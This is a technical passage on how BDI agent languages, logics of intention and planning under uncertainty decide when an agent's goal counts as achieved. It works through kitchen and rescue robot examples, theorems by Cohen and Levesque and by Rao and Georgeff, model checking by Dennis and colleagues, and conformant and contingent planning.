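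Messages pass through another check before they reach the belief base. Jason's social acceptance function can discard a message because of who sent it, and Williams compares it to a spam filter. By default it accepts everything, and the programmer has to supply a stricter version. A discarded message is lost to the whole agent, which is wasteful if robot2 is good at locating dirty plates and only bad at recognising cups. The programmer can make a finer distinction in the plan that ends the goal:

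```
+in_cupboard(cup)[source(S)] : trusted(S)
   <- .dropGoal(in_cupboard(cup), true).
```

The variable S stands for the belief's source, and the robot's initial beliefs might include `trusted(percept)` and `trusted(robot3)`. But the robot also checks `trusted(S)` against its belief base. If robot2 sends the message `trusted(robot2)` and the acceptance function allows it, robot2's next report about the cup will end the goal. To prevent this, the programmer has to write `trusted(S)[source(self)]`, so that only the robot's own entries determine which sources it trusts. The other two plans need the same condition.

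### Languages with the test built in

In AgentSpeak, programmers have to add the test themselves. The table compares AgentSpeak(L) and the Jason pattern with several languages that provide the test.

| Language | The goal g counts as achieved when | If a plan ends and the agent does not believe g |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak(L) | the plan for g ends | the goal still counts as achieved |
| Jason with the DG pattern | the agent already believes g, comes to believe it, or passes the closing test | the plan fails, and the agent abandons the goal unless it has a plan for the failure |
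| GOAL | g follows from the belief base | the goal stays in the goal base |
| CAN and CANPLAN2 | the success condition follows from the belief base | the agent starts again |
| Jadex, achieve goal with a target condition | the target condition holds in the belief base | the agent tries another plan if it has one |
| Gwendolen, achieve goal | the agent believes g | the agent selects a plan for g again |

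#### GOAL

GOAL, the language that de Boer and colleagues introduce, has no procedural goals at all. An agent's mental state is a pair ⟨Σ, Γ⟩, where Σ is the belief base and Γ is the goal base. No goal in Γ may follow from Σ, so an agent cannot have a goal that it already believes to be true. With B for belief and G for goal, this is the axiom

Bφ → ¬Gφ

To preserve it, the language has to adjust the goals whenever the beliefs change. If action a turns the belief base Σ into T(a, Σ), the new goal base is

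Γ \ {ψ ∈ Γ : T(a, Σ) ⊨ ψ}

That is, the interpreter deletes every goal that follows from the new beliefs. The programmer writes no test and so cannot forget one.

A goal can disappear in this way even if nobody has entered it as a belief, because it only has to follow logically from the agent's other beliefs. Suppose a programmer has told the robot that the cup is always either on the table or in the cupboard, forgetting that the robot might be carrying it. When the robot lifts the cup and records that it is no longer on the table, the belief base implies that the cup is in the cupboard, and the interpreter deletes the goal of putting it there. The error is in the general rule, since the belief about the table is correct. Jason's closing test can go wrong in the same way, because programmers can write rules there too and the test accepts whatever follows from them.

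In de Boer and colleagues' formal model, every action other than adopting or dropping a goal is an update of the belief base. One such action, ins(φ), inserts φ and thereby removes the goal φ if the agent had it. Their example agent buys two books for its user on a website. The last action in its program, `pay_cart`, makes `bought(book)` true in the belief base, which removes the goal of having bought a book. The model has no separate step in which the shop confirms the order, so the goal would disappear even if the bank refused the payment. Later versions of GOAL process percepts, but the rule that deletes goals still refers only to beliefs.

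If the robot later deletes the false statement that the cup is in the cupboard, the cup goal does not return, because the formula above only removes goals. The program must adopt the goal again, which it may do only after the false belief is gone.

#### CAN and CANPLAN2

CAN's construct Goal(s, P, f) tests the success condition s and the failure condition f on the agent's beliefs, much as the DG pattern tests g, but the two differ in timing. In the rules that Winikoff and colleagues give for CAN, the interpreter watches a set of conditions, and checking them takes precedence over every other step. If s holds, the interpreter stops the plan before the next action. The last plan of the DG pattern responds to an event, which may be out of date by the time `.dropGoal` runs. In the false run above, a CAN agent would drop the goal in cycle 2, before grasping the cup and while it still held the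 false belief. It would be just as wrong about the cup, but its decision would agree with its beliefs at that moment.

Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, extend CAN to a language called CANPLAN2, which can also plan ahead. For this it needs a description of what each action does, and it uses descriptions in the style of STRIPS. An action has a precondition, a list Φ⁺ of statements that it makes true, and a list Φ⁻ of statements that it makes false. When the agent carries out an action, the belief base B becomes

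(B \ Φ⁻) ∪ Φ⁺

So the action's expected effects enter the belief base at once, before any sensor has confirmed them.

For the kitchen robot, the description of `place(cup)` would include `in_cupboard(cup)` in its list Φ⁺. Once the robot has carried out the action, the success condition follows from its beliefs, and the goal ends. The robot's attempts to put the cup away fail with probability 0.2, so the goal would end wrongly in 20 tasks out of 100, compared with 2 for a robot that relies on looking afterwards. CANPLAN2 does let outside information correct the belief base, but the robot may no longer have the goal by the time the camera shows an empty shelf. A designer can avoid this by leaving `in_cupboard(cup)` out of Φ⁺ and waiting for the camera, but then the planner can't predict that placing the cup will achieve the goal, since it uses the same description to look ahead.

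#### Jadex, Gwendolen and AgentSpeak(ER)

Other languages let the programmer choose how to judge success for each goal. Jadex, for example, has several kinds of goal. A perform goal is about carrying out an action, as in AgentSpeak(L). The Jadex tutorial, Active Components' *Chapter 6. Using Goals*, gives the example of an agent that has to patrol a frontier. An achieve goal can have a target condition, which Jadex evaluates on the agent's beliefs. Without one, the goal counts as achieved as soon as one of its plans finishes without an error, as in the original AgentSpeak.

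Gwendolen, a BDI language that Louise Dennis and her colleagues developed with formal verification in mind, makes a similar distinction. The programmer labels each goal "achieve" or "perform". An achieve goal lasts until the agent believes it, and a perform goal ends when its plan finishes. A reader can tell the two apart by the label, whereas in Jason the reader has to look for the closing test.

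*AgentSpeak(ER)* (Ricci, Bordini and colleagues, 2018) extends AgentSpeak so that programmers can keep everything that concerns one goal together, including how the agent reacts to events while pursuing it. Programmers can also state a condition under which the agent should stop pursuing the goal. For a declarative goal, this condition normally includes the belief that the goal has come true. It can also include reasons for giving up, so knowing that a goal has ended is not enough to know why.

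#### Goals that something should not be so

Sardina and Padgham also let an agent adopt goals on its own initiative when it comes to hold certain beliefs. They illustrate this with a cleaning robot, using the rule

RoomDirty ∧ ¬Busy ⇝ Goal(¬RoomDirty, !clean, HasWork)

If the robot believes that the room is dirty and does not believe itself to be busy, it may adopt the goal that the room not be dirty. It pursues this goal by cleaning and gives up if other work arrives.

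The success condition here is negative, so in a BDI language that stores only positive statements, the robot achieves its goal as soon as `RoomDirty` leaves the belief base. That happens if the robot has cleaned the floor and its camera registers no more dirt. It also happens if the robot turns to face a clean wall and the interpreter deletes percepts that are no longer current, or if a plan executes `-RoomDirty`. Losing a true statement is therefore enough to cause a false success, whereas in the cup example a false statement has to be added. A programmer can avoid this by storing explicit negative statements, as Jason allows, and making the goal depend on a positive report that the floor is clean.

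## What can be proved about agents that stop when they believe they have succeeded

The cleaning robot can end its goal by turning to face a clean wall, and the kitchen robot can end its own because of a bowl. Before AgentSpeak existed, logicians were looking for conditions under which an agent that persists with a goal will actually achieve it. They wrote the agent's beliefs and goals as formulas, added assumptions about when the agent may give up, and derived what must happen in the world.

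### The persistent goal

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque published an influential account of this kind in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). Creel's *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2005) restates their definitions before revising them.

In this logic, a possible world is a whole history, a single line of events running from the past into the future. The formula (BEL x p) means that p holds in every history compatible with agent x's beliefs, and (GOAL x p) means that p holds in every history that x has chosen to aim for. ◇p means that p is true now or at some later time, and □p that it is true now and always will be. (LATER p) means that p is false now but will become true. Let x be the kitchen robot and p the statement that the cup is in the cupboard. The robot has a persistent goal, written (P-GOAL x p), if three clauses hold together:

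- (GOAL x (LATER p)): the robot aims for the cup to be in the cupboard later.
- (BEL x ¬p): it believes that the cup is not there now.
- [BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p)) ¬(GOAL x (LATER p))]: it will not drop the goal before it comes to believe either that the cup is in the cupboard or that it never will be.

The first clause contains the satisfaction condition, and the last contains the stopping test. Creel points out that the last clause describes the agent's conduct over time and that the agent need not be aware of it, so the agent can be wrong about its own commitments.

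### From persistence to success

Cohen and Levesque's main result about persistent goals is a theorem that they call "From persistence to eventualities":

((P-GOAL y p) ∧ □(COMPETENT y p) ∧ ¬[BEFORE (BEL y □¬p) ¬(GOAL y (LATER p))]) → ◇p

An agent is competent about p if p is true whenever the agent believes it. So the theorem concerns an agent that has the persistent goal p, is always competent about p, and drops the goal without first coming to believe that p will never be true. For such an agent, p is true sooner or later. With the robot and the cup, the reasoning goes like this:

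1. At some point the robot drops the goal. Cohen and Levesque assume "no infinite persistence", which means that no agent keeps such a goal for ever.
2. By then the robot has believed either that the cup is in the cupboard or that it never will be, because the goal was persistent.
3. It has not believed that the cup will never be there, by the theorem's last premise. So it has believed that the cup is in the cupboard.
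4. The robot is competent about this, so the cup was in the cupboard when the robot believed it.

Only the fourth step of the proof is about the cupboard. The first three steps were still true of the kitchen robot when its camera registered a bowl as the cup. The robot never came to believe that putting the cup away was impossible, it came to believe that the cup was in the cupboard, and it dropped the goal with the cup still in its gripper. Without the premise of competence, the proof ends at ◇(BEL y p), which means that the robot will at some time believe that the cup is in the cupboard.

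The premise that the robot is never wrong when it believes p is stronger than necessary, because the fourth step of the proof uses only the belief that allows the robot to stop. For a robot with a fallible camera, the corresponding premise is that this particular belief has a low probability of being false.

### Three commitment strategies

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Rao and Georgeff prove the result about belief and the result about the world as separate theorems. They treat intention as a basic attitude with its own symbol, INTEND, whereas Cohen and Levesque define it as a kind of persistent goal. They model the future as a tree whose branches are the different ways events could go. Something is *inevitable* if it holds on every branch from the present onwards, and *optional* if it holds on at least one.

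A commitment strategy is a rule of the form

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) ⊃ inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U …)

The symbol ⊃ means "implies" and U means "until". If the agent intends that φ will come about on every branch, it will keep this intention until the condition after U holds. An agent that keeps the intention for ever also obeys the rule. The three strategies differ only in the condition:

| Strategy | Condition after U | When the robot may drop its intention |
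|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) | It believes that the cup is in the cupboard |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) | It believes that the cup is in the cupboard, or no longer believes that the cup can get there |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) | It believes that the cup is in the cupboard, or no longer has the goal of getting it there |

If the cup shatters on the floor, a single-minded robot that notices can give up. A blindly committed robot must keep its intention. Rao and Georgeff also require agents to believe that what they intend is possible, so this robot must go on believing that the cup can reach the cupboard. An open-minded robot can give up too, and it can drop the intention even while the cup is intact, for instance because the owner has changed her mind.

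Single-minded commitment resembles a persistent goal but is slightly easier to abandon. A single-minded robot may stop if it hears a crash and no longer has any opinion on whether the cup can be put away. A robot with a persistent goal must continue until it believes that the cup will never be in the cupboard.

Either robot could be wrong about this, perhaps because somebody else's cup made the noise. *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* describes agents that drop a goal they believe impossible but may readopt it if they later believe they were mistaken. An agent that wrongly believed it had succeeded needs a similar rule, because none of the three strategies makes it take up the goal again.

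#### The theorems

Rao and Georgeff assume that an agent gives up each of its intentions eventually. For a blindly committed agent, their first theorem follows almost immediately:

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) ⊃ inevitable ◇BEL(φ)

The agent either keeps the intention forever or comes to believe φ. The assumption rules out the first, so the agent must eventually believe φ. For the theorem to hold for a single-minded agent, the agent must also continue to believe φ is possible until it believes φ has been achieved. An open-minded agent must instead keep φ as a goal until then.

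The second theorem adds the axiom of true beliefs,

BEL(φ) ⊃ φ

and concludes that inevitable ◇φ holds for agents with any of the three strategies. This axiom does the same work as competence in Cohen and Levesque's theorem.

Without the axiom of true beliefs, the theorem does not depend on how the belief arises. A robot whose tidying plan ends by adding a mental note satisfies the conclusion as well as one that looks into the cupboard. So does the blindly committed robot with the shattered cup. It can drop its intention only by believing that the cup is in the cupboard, and we assume that it will drop the intention, so it will come to believe this even though the cup no longer exists. If we add the axiom, the assumptions contradict each other, and no such robot is possible.

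Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that real agents will often violate the axiom, because it covers beliefs about whether the agent's intentions will be realised. They suggest limiting it to beliefs about the present or about basic actions. The version limited to the present would still be enough for the kitchen robot's proof, because the belief that the cup is in the cupboard is about the present. But a robot whose camera mistakes bowls for cups would violate that version too.

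Rao and Georgeff also call the first two theorems "not as useful as one would like", because neither proof uses the axiom that agents act on their intentions. The conclusion is the same whether the robot drives to the table or stays in its charging station. Their third theorem therefore concerns a single-minded agent that performs only actions it intends and keeps its relevant beliefs while it does so. For example, if the robot believes before driving to the table that the cup can still reach the cupboard afterwards, it must still believe this when it arrives. They consider this reasonable in a world without surprises. Such an agent will come to believe φ, and if its beliefs are also true, φ will come about.

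Even in this logic, an agent that intends an action is guaranteed only to attempt it and then believe that it has made the attempt. It need not know whether the attempt worked. For example, a robot that opens an empty gripper above the shelf has acted as the theorem requires, even though it has put nothing on the shelf.

The third theorem bears on the "Little Nell" problem, raised by Drew McDermott in 1982, in which an agent makes a plan, predicts that the plan will achieve its goal, concludes that the goal is taken care of, and drops the plan. The kitchen robot would leave the cup on the table because it expected the cup to be in the cupboard soon. Rao and Georgeff's agent avoids this because it can reason that its prediction depends on carrying out its intentions. The stopping test also helps, because it requires the agent to believe that φ is true now, not just that φ will be true.

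### Why persistence is not enough

Munindar Singh attacked Cohen and Levesque's theorem with an example that Creel quotes. In it, Singh adopts the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. Singh is competent about this goal, because he will not believe Kohl is there unless it is true, and he never comes to believe that it will never happen. The theorem then implies that Kohl will be on the summit, although neither of them has to try and Kohl need not know that Singh has the goal.

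The theorem follows from its assumptions, so the problem must be in the assumptions. In reality Singh would either keep the goal in vain until he dies or get bored and drop it. "No infinite persistence" excludes endless waiting, and the definition of a persistent goal excludes boredom. This leaves only agents who come to believe that they have succeeded, and the assumption of competence guarantees that they are right. Because the assumptions rule out futile persistence, the theorem gives no evidence that persistence works.

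Singh makes the same objection to Rao and Georgeff's result in *Combining Intentions and Know-How*, and sums it up as "Fanaticism is no cure for incompetence." An agent may be able to recognise a condition without knowing how to bring it about. Someone who intends to swim across a river will not succeed if she walks away from the bank, or if the only way she knows to cross is by a bridge.

In his own theorem, Singh assumes that the agent has a strategy, that successfully carrying out the strategy always leads to p, and that the agent knows how to carry it out. He also requires the agent to perform an action that its strategy selects. A strategy selects an action only if the agent knows that, whatever the outcome, it will have succeeded or will know how to continue. Under these conditions, p comes about in the course of events that actually occurs. The theorem still requires true beliefs,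 because an agent can know only what is true.

By this standard, the kitchen robot does not know how to put the cup away, since any attempt can fail. The probability of four failures in a row is only 0.0016 if they are independent, but an endless series of failures remains possible. Singh recognises this difficulty, writing that he knows how to drive to work but will get there only if the car does not break down and the bridge on his route does not collapse. He proposes requiring success only under normal conditions, but leaves open how to determine which conditions are normal.

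In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) repair the theory by assuming that agents don't procrastinate forever. If an agent has a persistent goal p and never comes to believe that p is impossible, it must at some point settle on a sequence of actions and believe that it is about to carry them out and so bring about p. If this belief is true, the agent's own actions bring about p.

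Singh's example no longer works, because the agent would have to believe that he was about to put Kohl on the summit. But the proof now depends on a correct prediction, which is harder to make than a correct observation. The kitchen robot, for example, is wrong far more often if it predicts the result of its next attempt than if it looks in the cupboard afterwards.

### Checking a program instead of an ideal agent

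The logicians' theorems apply to any agent that satisfies their axioms, but a programmer wants to know about one particular program. Model checking explores every possible run of a program, or of a model of it, and tests whether a given property holds in all of them. Dennis and colleagues apply this method to BDI programs and mostly check properties of the agent's beliefs. Instead of the conventional safety property □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens, they check □B¬bad, that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening, where B stands for the agent's belief. Similarly, instead of ◇good they check ◇B good, that the agent will eventually believe that something good has happened.

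One example is a robot searching a collapsed building for a trapped person. The building is a three-by-three grid, and the robot can detect a human only on its own square. It moves from one unchecked square to another until its sensors detect a human or it has marked every square as empty. The checker contains no model of the building. Whenever the robot asks for percepts, the checker explores both the case where the sensors report a human and the case where they do not, so its results hold whatever the sensors report.

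Dennis and colleagues verified this property of the program:

□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

Whenever the robot believes that it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. Verification also showed that if the robot never believes that it sees a human, it will eventually believe, for each of the nine squares, that it has been there.

The second property implies little about the building, as the printed program shows. Each plan for moving adds the belief that the robot is on the new square before issuing the command to drive there. If the wheels spin on the spot and the motors report no fault, the robot will eventually believe that it has visited all nine squares and that each was empty. It will then believe that it can leave, and both verified properties will hold.

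To prove that the robot finds the human, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions:

- The robot believes that it sees a human if and only if it is on the human's square.
- The robot believes that it is on a given square if and only if it is there.
- The human does not move.

An automatic theorem prover derived from these assumptions and the second verified property that the robot will eventually be on the human's square and believe that it sees the human. The assumptions about sensing and movement are true-belief premises, but they are stricter than BEL(φ) ⊃ φ because they also require the robot to believe φ when φ is true. A robot that reached the right square but overlooked the human would mark the square as empty and drive on. The assumption about the human is needed because a true belief can go out of date. The robot may never find someone who crawls from an unchecked square to one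 it has already checked.

A second example, a robot that lifts rubble, shows that a more careful stopping test can leave less that can be proved. One version of the robot concludes that the human is free once it has moved some rubble. Another keeps lifting until its sensors indicate that the area is clear. Dennis and colleagues can't verify that the careful version will eventually believe that the human is free, because its sensors may never indicate this. They can verify only that, once it believes it knows where the human is, it will either form an intention to free the human or already believe that the human is free. To prove more, they have to assume that a robot with this intention will eventually believe that the rubble is gone. The proof for the hasty version needs no such assumption, because its program adds the belief after it moves some rubble. Proving that an agent will believe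 it has succeeded is therefore a reason to prefer its program only if someone has also compared what each program requires before it forms that belief.

#### The argument for stopping at beliefs

Dennis and colleagues think verification should cover the agent's choices rather than their effects. Nobody can exhaustively check an autonomous system together with the physical world, which is continuous and unpredictable. Any attempt must use a simplified model of the world, and the simplifications may be buried so deep that neither the model's users nor its builders notice them. Dennis and colleagues instead check the program alone and state their assumptions about the world as separate formulae, which users can read. This also takes less computation, and engineers can analyse the motors and controllers with methods better suited to them.

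Another of their reasons concerns responsibility. In many of these systems the agent replaces a pilot or operator, and the question is whether it would make the same decisions as a person with the same information. We don't usually accuse a pilot of a bad decision if a faulty instrument misled her. Dennis and colleagues consider it most important to establish that the agent never deliberately chooses what it believes to be unsafe.

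The obvious objection is that the person under the rubble wants to be found, and a correct decision on false information is of no use to her. Suppose the searching robot had the kitchen camera's error rates, looked once on each square and stopped at the first sighting, and the human was equally likely to be on any of the nine squares. If the errors are independent, the robot finds the human with probability

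0.8 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁸) ÷ 9 ≈ 0.54

In about 32 of every 100 searches, the program reports a human on an empty square before it reaches the right one. In about 14, it reaches the right square but overlooks the human. The program satisfies both verified properties in all 100 searches. The theorem about finding the human doesn't cover the 46 failures, because its assumption about the sensors is false in each of them.

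An agent can also pass a check on its beliefs because it lacks information. The formula □B¬bad requires the agent to believe that nothing bad is happening, but Dennis and colleagues paraphrase it as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is weaker. A kitchen robot without a smoke detector never believes that the kitchen is on fire, so it passes the weaker check even when there is a fire. Their checker's property language applies B only to simple positive statements, so a programmer who wants the stronger check has to introduce a statement such as "the kitchen is safe" and decide what evidence the robot needs before it adds this to its belief base.

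The objection limits what the check can guarantee, but the check is still useful. If a program can choose an action that it believes will hurt someone, better sensors won't fix the fault, but model checking can find it before anyone builds the robot. The separate assumptions also give engineers a list of what to test on the real machine. For the searching robot, they would have to measure how often its sensors miss a person or report one who isn't there, and how often its wheels fail to take it where it believes it is.

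## Success in every possible world, and goals of finding out

Rao and Georgeff had to assume that an agent's belief in its own success is true. A planner that works over sets of possible worlds can derive this from assumptions about the starting situation, sensor reports and the effects of actions. An engineer can examine each assumption separately.

In this kind of planning, the belief state is a set of worlds without probabilities. A goal holds in the belief state if it holds in every world in the set, so the robot keeps working if the goal is false in even one of them.

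### Plans with and without looking

Suppose the kitchen robot's goal is for the cupboard door to be shut, but it does not know whether the door is open. Its belief state is {open, shut}. The goal is true in only one of these worlds, so it does not yet hold in the belief state. The robot can push the door or look at it. Pushing shuts an open door and leaves a shut door shut. Looking doesn't move the door, but lets the robot find out whether it is open.

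The planner predicts the result of a push by applying it to each world. Both worlds become "shut", so the new belief state is {shut} and the goal holds. The robot can stop, although it never learned whether the door was initially open. This plan is *conformant* because it uses no observations and succeeds from every possible starting world. A *contingent* plan has branches, and the robot chooses between them based on what it observes.

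| Plan | After the first step | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Conformant: push | {shut} | {shut} |
| Contingent: look, and push if the door is open | {open} or {shut}, depending on the image | {shut} in both branches |

Smith and Weld's *Conformant Graphplan* (1998) recommends contingent plans where sensing is cheap and acting is expensive or dangerous. Where sensing is difficult, a conformant plan may be the only option. For example, it may be hard to tell whether a surgical instrument is sterile but easy to sterilise it.

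Sometimes there is no conformant plan. Some cupboards have a push latch, so a push shuts an open door but opens a shut one. A push therefore turns {open, shut} into {shut, open}, which is the same set. The robot will not know that the door is shut unless it looks, however often it pushes.

Smith and Weld illustrate a similar difficulty with a puzzle from Drew McDermott. One of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in a toilet disarms it. A planner that can't tell which package it is can dunk both. Smith and Weld then add that each dunk clogs the toilet, which prevents further dunking. Dunking the package with the bomb still works in each possible world, but no single plan works in both. Without sensing, the planner can't limit an action to the world it chose the action for. If it dunks the first package to disarm a bomb there, it must also consider the world where the bomb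 is in the second package, in which the same dunk clogs the toilet and leaves the bomb armed.

Conformant actions are common on computers. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a planner for a "softbot", a software robot that issues Unix commands. To make every file in a directory readable by the user's group, the softbot can run `chmod g+r *` without knowing which files are there, but to print every file, it has to list them first.

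### Why a believed success is then a real one

Let Bₜ be the belief state after t steps and wₜ the actual world state. Res(w, a) is the set of worlds to which action a can lead from w, according to the planner's model. After action a and observation o, the new belief state is

Bₜ₊₁ = {w′ : w′ ∈ Res(w, a) for some w ∈ Bₜ, and o is possible in w′}

If the robot observes nothing, the last condition drops out. The soundness result has three premises:

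- *Start:* the actual initial world w₀ is in B₀.
- *Actions:* when the robot carries out a in the actual world wₜ, the world that results is in Res(wₜ, a).
- *Sensing:* whatever the robot observes, the model counts that observation as possible in the actual world.

The proof is by induction. By the start premise, w₀ is in B₀. Suppose that wₜ is in Bₜ. By the action premise, wₜ₊₁ is in Res(wₜ, a), and by the sensing premise, the observation does not rule it out. So wₜ₊₁ is in Bₜ₊₁. The actual world is therefore in the belief state at every step, and if the goal holds in every world in the belief state, it holds in the actual world.

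The premises allow the model to be imprecise by including worlds that could never occur. These extra worlds can't produce a false success, because the goal must then hold in more worlds. They can only keep the robot working longer than necessary or prevent it from finding a plan. Leaving out a world is more serious, because it may be the actual one, and the robot could then conclude that it has succeeded when it hasn't.

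Petrick and Levesque (2002), in *Knowledge Equivalence in Combined Action Theories*, report a version of this result that Scherl and Levesque proved in logic. A situation s is a history of actions from some starting point, and K(s′, s) means that, as far as an agent in s knows, it could be in s′. If a is an action that senses whether φ is true, the rule is

K(s″, do(a, s)) ≡ ∃s′ [s″ = do(a, s′) ∧ K(s′, s) ∧ (φ[s] ≡ φ[s′])]

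Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing a in s, and φ[s] means that φ is true in s. The agent takes every situation it considered possible, applies the action, and discards those that differ from the real one on whether φ is true. If the agent considered the real situation s possible, setting s′ = s makes all three conditions true, so the agent still considers the real situation possible after the action.

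Only the start premise must be assumed here, because the rule guarantees the other two. The function do produces both the real next situation and the imagined ones, and sensing can't give the agent false information, as in most of the logics that Khan surveys. In a kitchen, a programmer writes Res, but the hinges and the latch determine what the door does, so Res may be wrong.

### A latch that the model omits

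Suppose the cupboard's latch is broken, so the door springs open after every push, and the planner's model does not include latches. The robot pushes the door and its belief state becomes {shut}. The goal now holds in every world the robot considers possible, so it stops, even though the door is open. The action premise was false because the real outcome of the push was not in Res.

If the robot looks before it stops, its camera shows an open door. No world in {shut} is compatible with this observation, so the belief state becomes empty. By the usual convention in logic, any statement is true of every member of an empty set, so the belief state satisfies both the goal that the door is shut and the statement that it is open. A program that applied the definition literally would report success on seeing the open door. The programmer can prevent this by treating an empty belief state as evidence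 that one of the premises is false. In this example only an observation can empty the set, so a robot following the conformant plan gets no warning.

The designer could instead add the latch to the model:

| World before the push | World after the push |
|---|---|
| Open, latch intact | Shut, latch intact |
| Shut, latch intact | Shut, latch intact |
| Open, latch broken | Open, latch broken |
| Shut, latch broken | Open, latch broken |

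If all four worlds are possible at the start, two remain after the push, and the door is open in one of them. The robot now has to look, and if it sees an open door, it can conclude that the latch is broken and ask for help. But no plan is certain to get the door shut. "Success in every possible world" means success in every world the designer included, so a designer who also adds warped wood, loose hinges and children may find that no household task has a guaranteed plan. Smith and Weld's planner has no measure of likelihood, so a one-in-a-million fault rules out a plan just as a common one does.

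One response is to attach probabilities to the worlds. Claßen and Delgrande (2021) instead give each situation a whole number for its plausibility, and change these numbers after each action. Their approach is for agents whose knowledge, actions and sensors can all be wrong. For the cupboard, a designer could rank an intact latch as more plausible than a broken one and have the robot believe whatever is true in the most plausible worlds. After the push, the robot would believe that the door was shut. If it then saw an open door, it would believe that the latch was broken, unless the designer had ranked a camera error as more plausible than a broken latch. The robot might still stop while the door was open, but a later observation could correct its belief.

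The action premise also fails if someone else opens the door after the push. Golden and colleagues assume that no hidden outside event makes the softbot's information false, which in practice means that the world changes more slowly than the softbot plans and acts. They note that the working softbot relaxes this assumption by giving its beliefs expiry times and having ways to recover from errors caused by incorrect information.

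### Reaching the goal and recognising it

Even with a correct model, a robot can achieve its goal without being able to tell when. In the push latch example, the door is shut before the first push if it started shut, and after the first push if it started open. It is therefore certain to be shut at one of these two moments, but the robot doesn't know which. To *reach* a goal, the robot needs a plan under which, in each possible world, the goal is true at some time. It can *recognise* the goal only at a time when the goal is true in all the worlds it still considers possible.

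The distinction matters in mechanical assembly, where a robot may have to put a peg into a hole when the clearance is smaller than the error in its position sensor. *Automatic Synthesis of Fine-Motion Strategies for Robots* (Lozano-Pérez, Mason and Taylor, 1984) describes how to compute strategies for such tasks from the shapes of the parts and explicit estimates of sensing and control errors. The robot uses compliant motion, giving way on contact and sliding along a surface instead of pressing against it.

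Their method works backwards from the goal. For a given motion, the planner looks for a region of starting positions from which the robot is certain to reach the goal and to recognise that it has arrived. This region is a *preimage* of the goal. If the robot might start outside it, the planner takes the preimage as a new goal and looks for a motion that leads there.

Erdmann, in *On Motion Planning with Uncertainty*, treats reaching the goal and recognising success separately. He computes a *backprojection*, the region from which a motion is guaranteed to reach the goal, whether or not the robot can tell that it has. He then asks what conditions the goal and the backprojection must satisfy for the robot to recognise success.

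Whether the robot can recognize success depends on its sensor. Suppose the kitchen robot slides the cup along a shelf and has to stop it within a marked strip. Its position sensor is wrong by up to 1 cm in either direction, and the robot judges by the current reading alone. If the sensor reads 40 cm, the cup is somewhere between 39 and 41 cm, so the robot can be sure of success only if this whole range is inside the strip.

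- If the strip is narrower than 2 cm, no reading is ever enough, although the cup is certain to cross the strip.
- If it is between 2 and 4 cm wide, some readings would be enough, but the sensor may not produce one while the cup is crossing.
- If it is at least 4 cm wide, the robot is certain to recognise success, provided that it reads the sensor continuously. When the cup is in the middle of the strip, every reading that the sensor can give is good enough.

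Better sensors are one way for the robot to be sure that the cup is in a narrow strip. Another is to attach a raised edge at the far end of the strip and have the robot push the cup until the edge stops it. Contact with the edge shows that the cup has arrived. Even a robot without a force sensor could push for long enough to be sure, which would be a conformant plan.

### Planning with statements about knowledge

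With n statements that can each be true or false, there are up to 2ⁿ possible worlds, or more than a million for 20 statements. Petrick and Bacchus, in *A Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing*, avoid listing worlds by storing statements about what the agent knows. In their logic, K(φ) means that φ is true in every world the agent considers possible. Their planner has four stores:

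| Store | Example of an entry | What the entry means |
|---|---|---|
| K_f | readable(paper.tex) | The agent knows that the file is readable |
| K_w | broken(vase) | The agent knows whether the vase is broken, or will know once it has carried out the plan so far |
| K_v | size(paper.tex) | The same for the size of the file |
| K_x | infected(I₁), infected(I₂) | The agent knows that exactly one of the two is true |

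The planner treats a statement missing from K_f as not known rather than false. If a statement is in K_w, the planner may add a branch on it, because the agent will know which branch to take when it gets there.

An action is a list of changes to the stores. For example, to drop an object, the agent must know that it is holding the object and that the object is not broken. Dropping it removes both facts from K_f and adds that the object is on the floor. If the agent knows that the object is fragile, the action also adds that the object is broken. Otherwise, the agent no longer knows whether the object is broken. It can then use `inspect`, which adds that question to K_w.

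A goal is a set of queries to these stores, and a plan must satisfy every query in every state of knowledge in which it could end. The test therefore checks only the agent's knowledge. If the agent knows that it has achieved a goal, it has in fact done so, because Petrick and Bacchus assume that the agent's knowledge is incomplete but correct, meaning that the real world is among those the agent considers possible.

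This method saves computation but can't express everything that a set of worlds can. For example, the planner can't store the information that at least one of two statements is true and perhaps both. The programmer can also make mistakes in describing how an action changes the agent's knowledge, which a planner that uses possible worlds works out from what the action does to the world. If she forgets the line that removes "not broken", the agent will still believe the vase is intact after dropping it. Petrick and Levesque address this problem for a related system by translating a possible-worlds description into rules about knowledge. They prove that, under certain restrictions, both give the same known facts after any sequence of actions.

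Petrick and Bacchus also allow negative queries, so a user could give the agent the goal of *not* knowing whether the vase is broken. An agent that knew the vase was intact could achieve this goal by dropping it, if the agent did not know whether the vase was fragile.

### Learning the colour of a door by painting it

A knowledge goal is a goal of finding something out. In Petrick and Bacchus's notation, K_w(broken(vase)) requires the agent to know whether the vase is broken. The agent can achieve this by inspecting the vase or, if it has a hammer, by smashing the vase, since it then knows that the vase is broken. It can't use their `drop` action in the same way, because it may drop an object only if it already knows that the object is not broken.

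The same problem arises if the owner asks the robot what colour her front door is. Suppose a programmer writes her question as the goal that, for some colour c, the robot knows that the door is c. The robot can achieve this goal by looking at the door, but it can also achieve it by painting the door white without looking, because the door is then white in every possible world.

The robot with the paintbrush is right that the door is white, and all three premises of the soundness result can be true. But the owner wanted to know what colour the door was when she asked, and the stopping test concerns its colour at the end. Each possible world has to include the door's history to express this difference. If the door was green or red at the start, two worlds remain after the painting, one in which a green door has become white and one in which a red door has. The robot knows the present colour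 but not the original one, which is now hidden under the paint.

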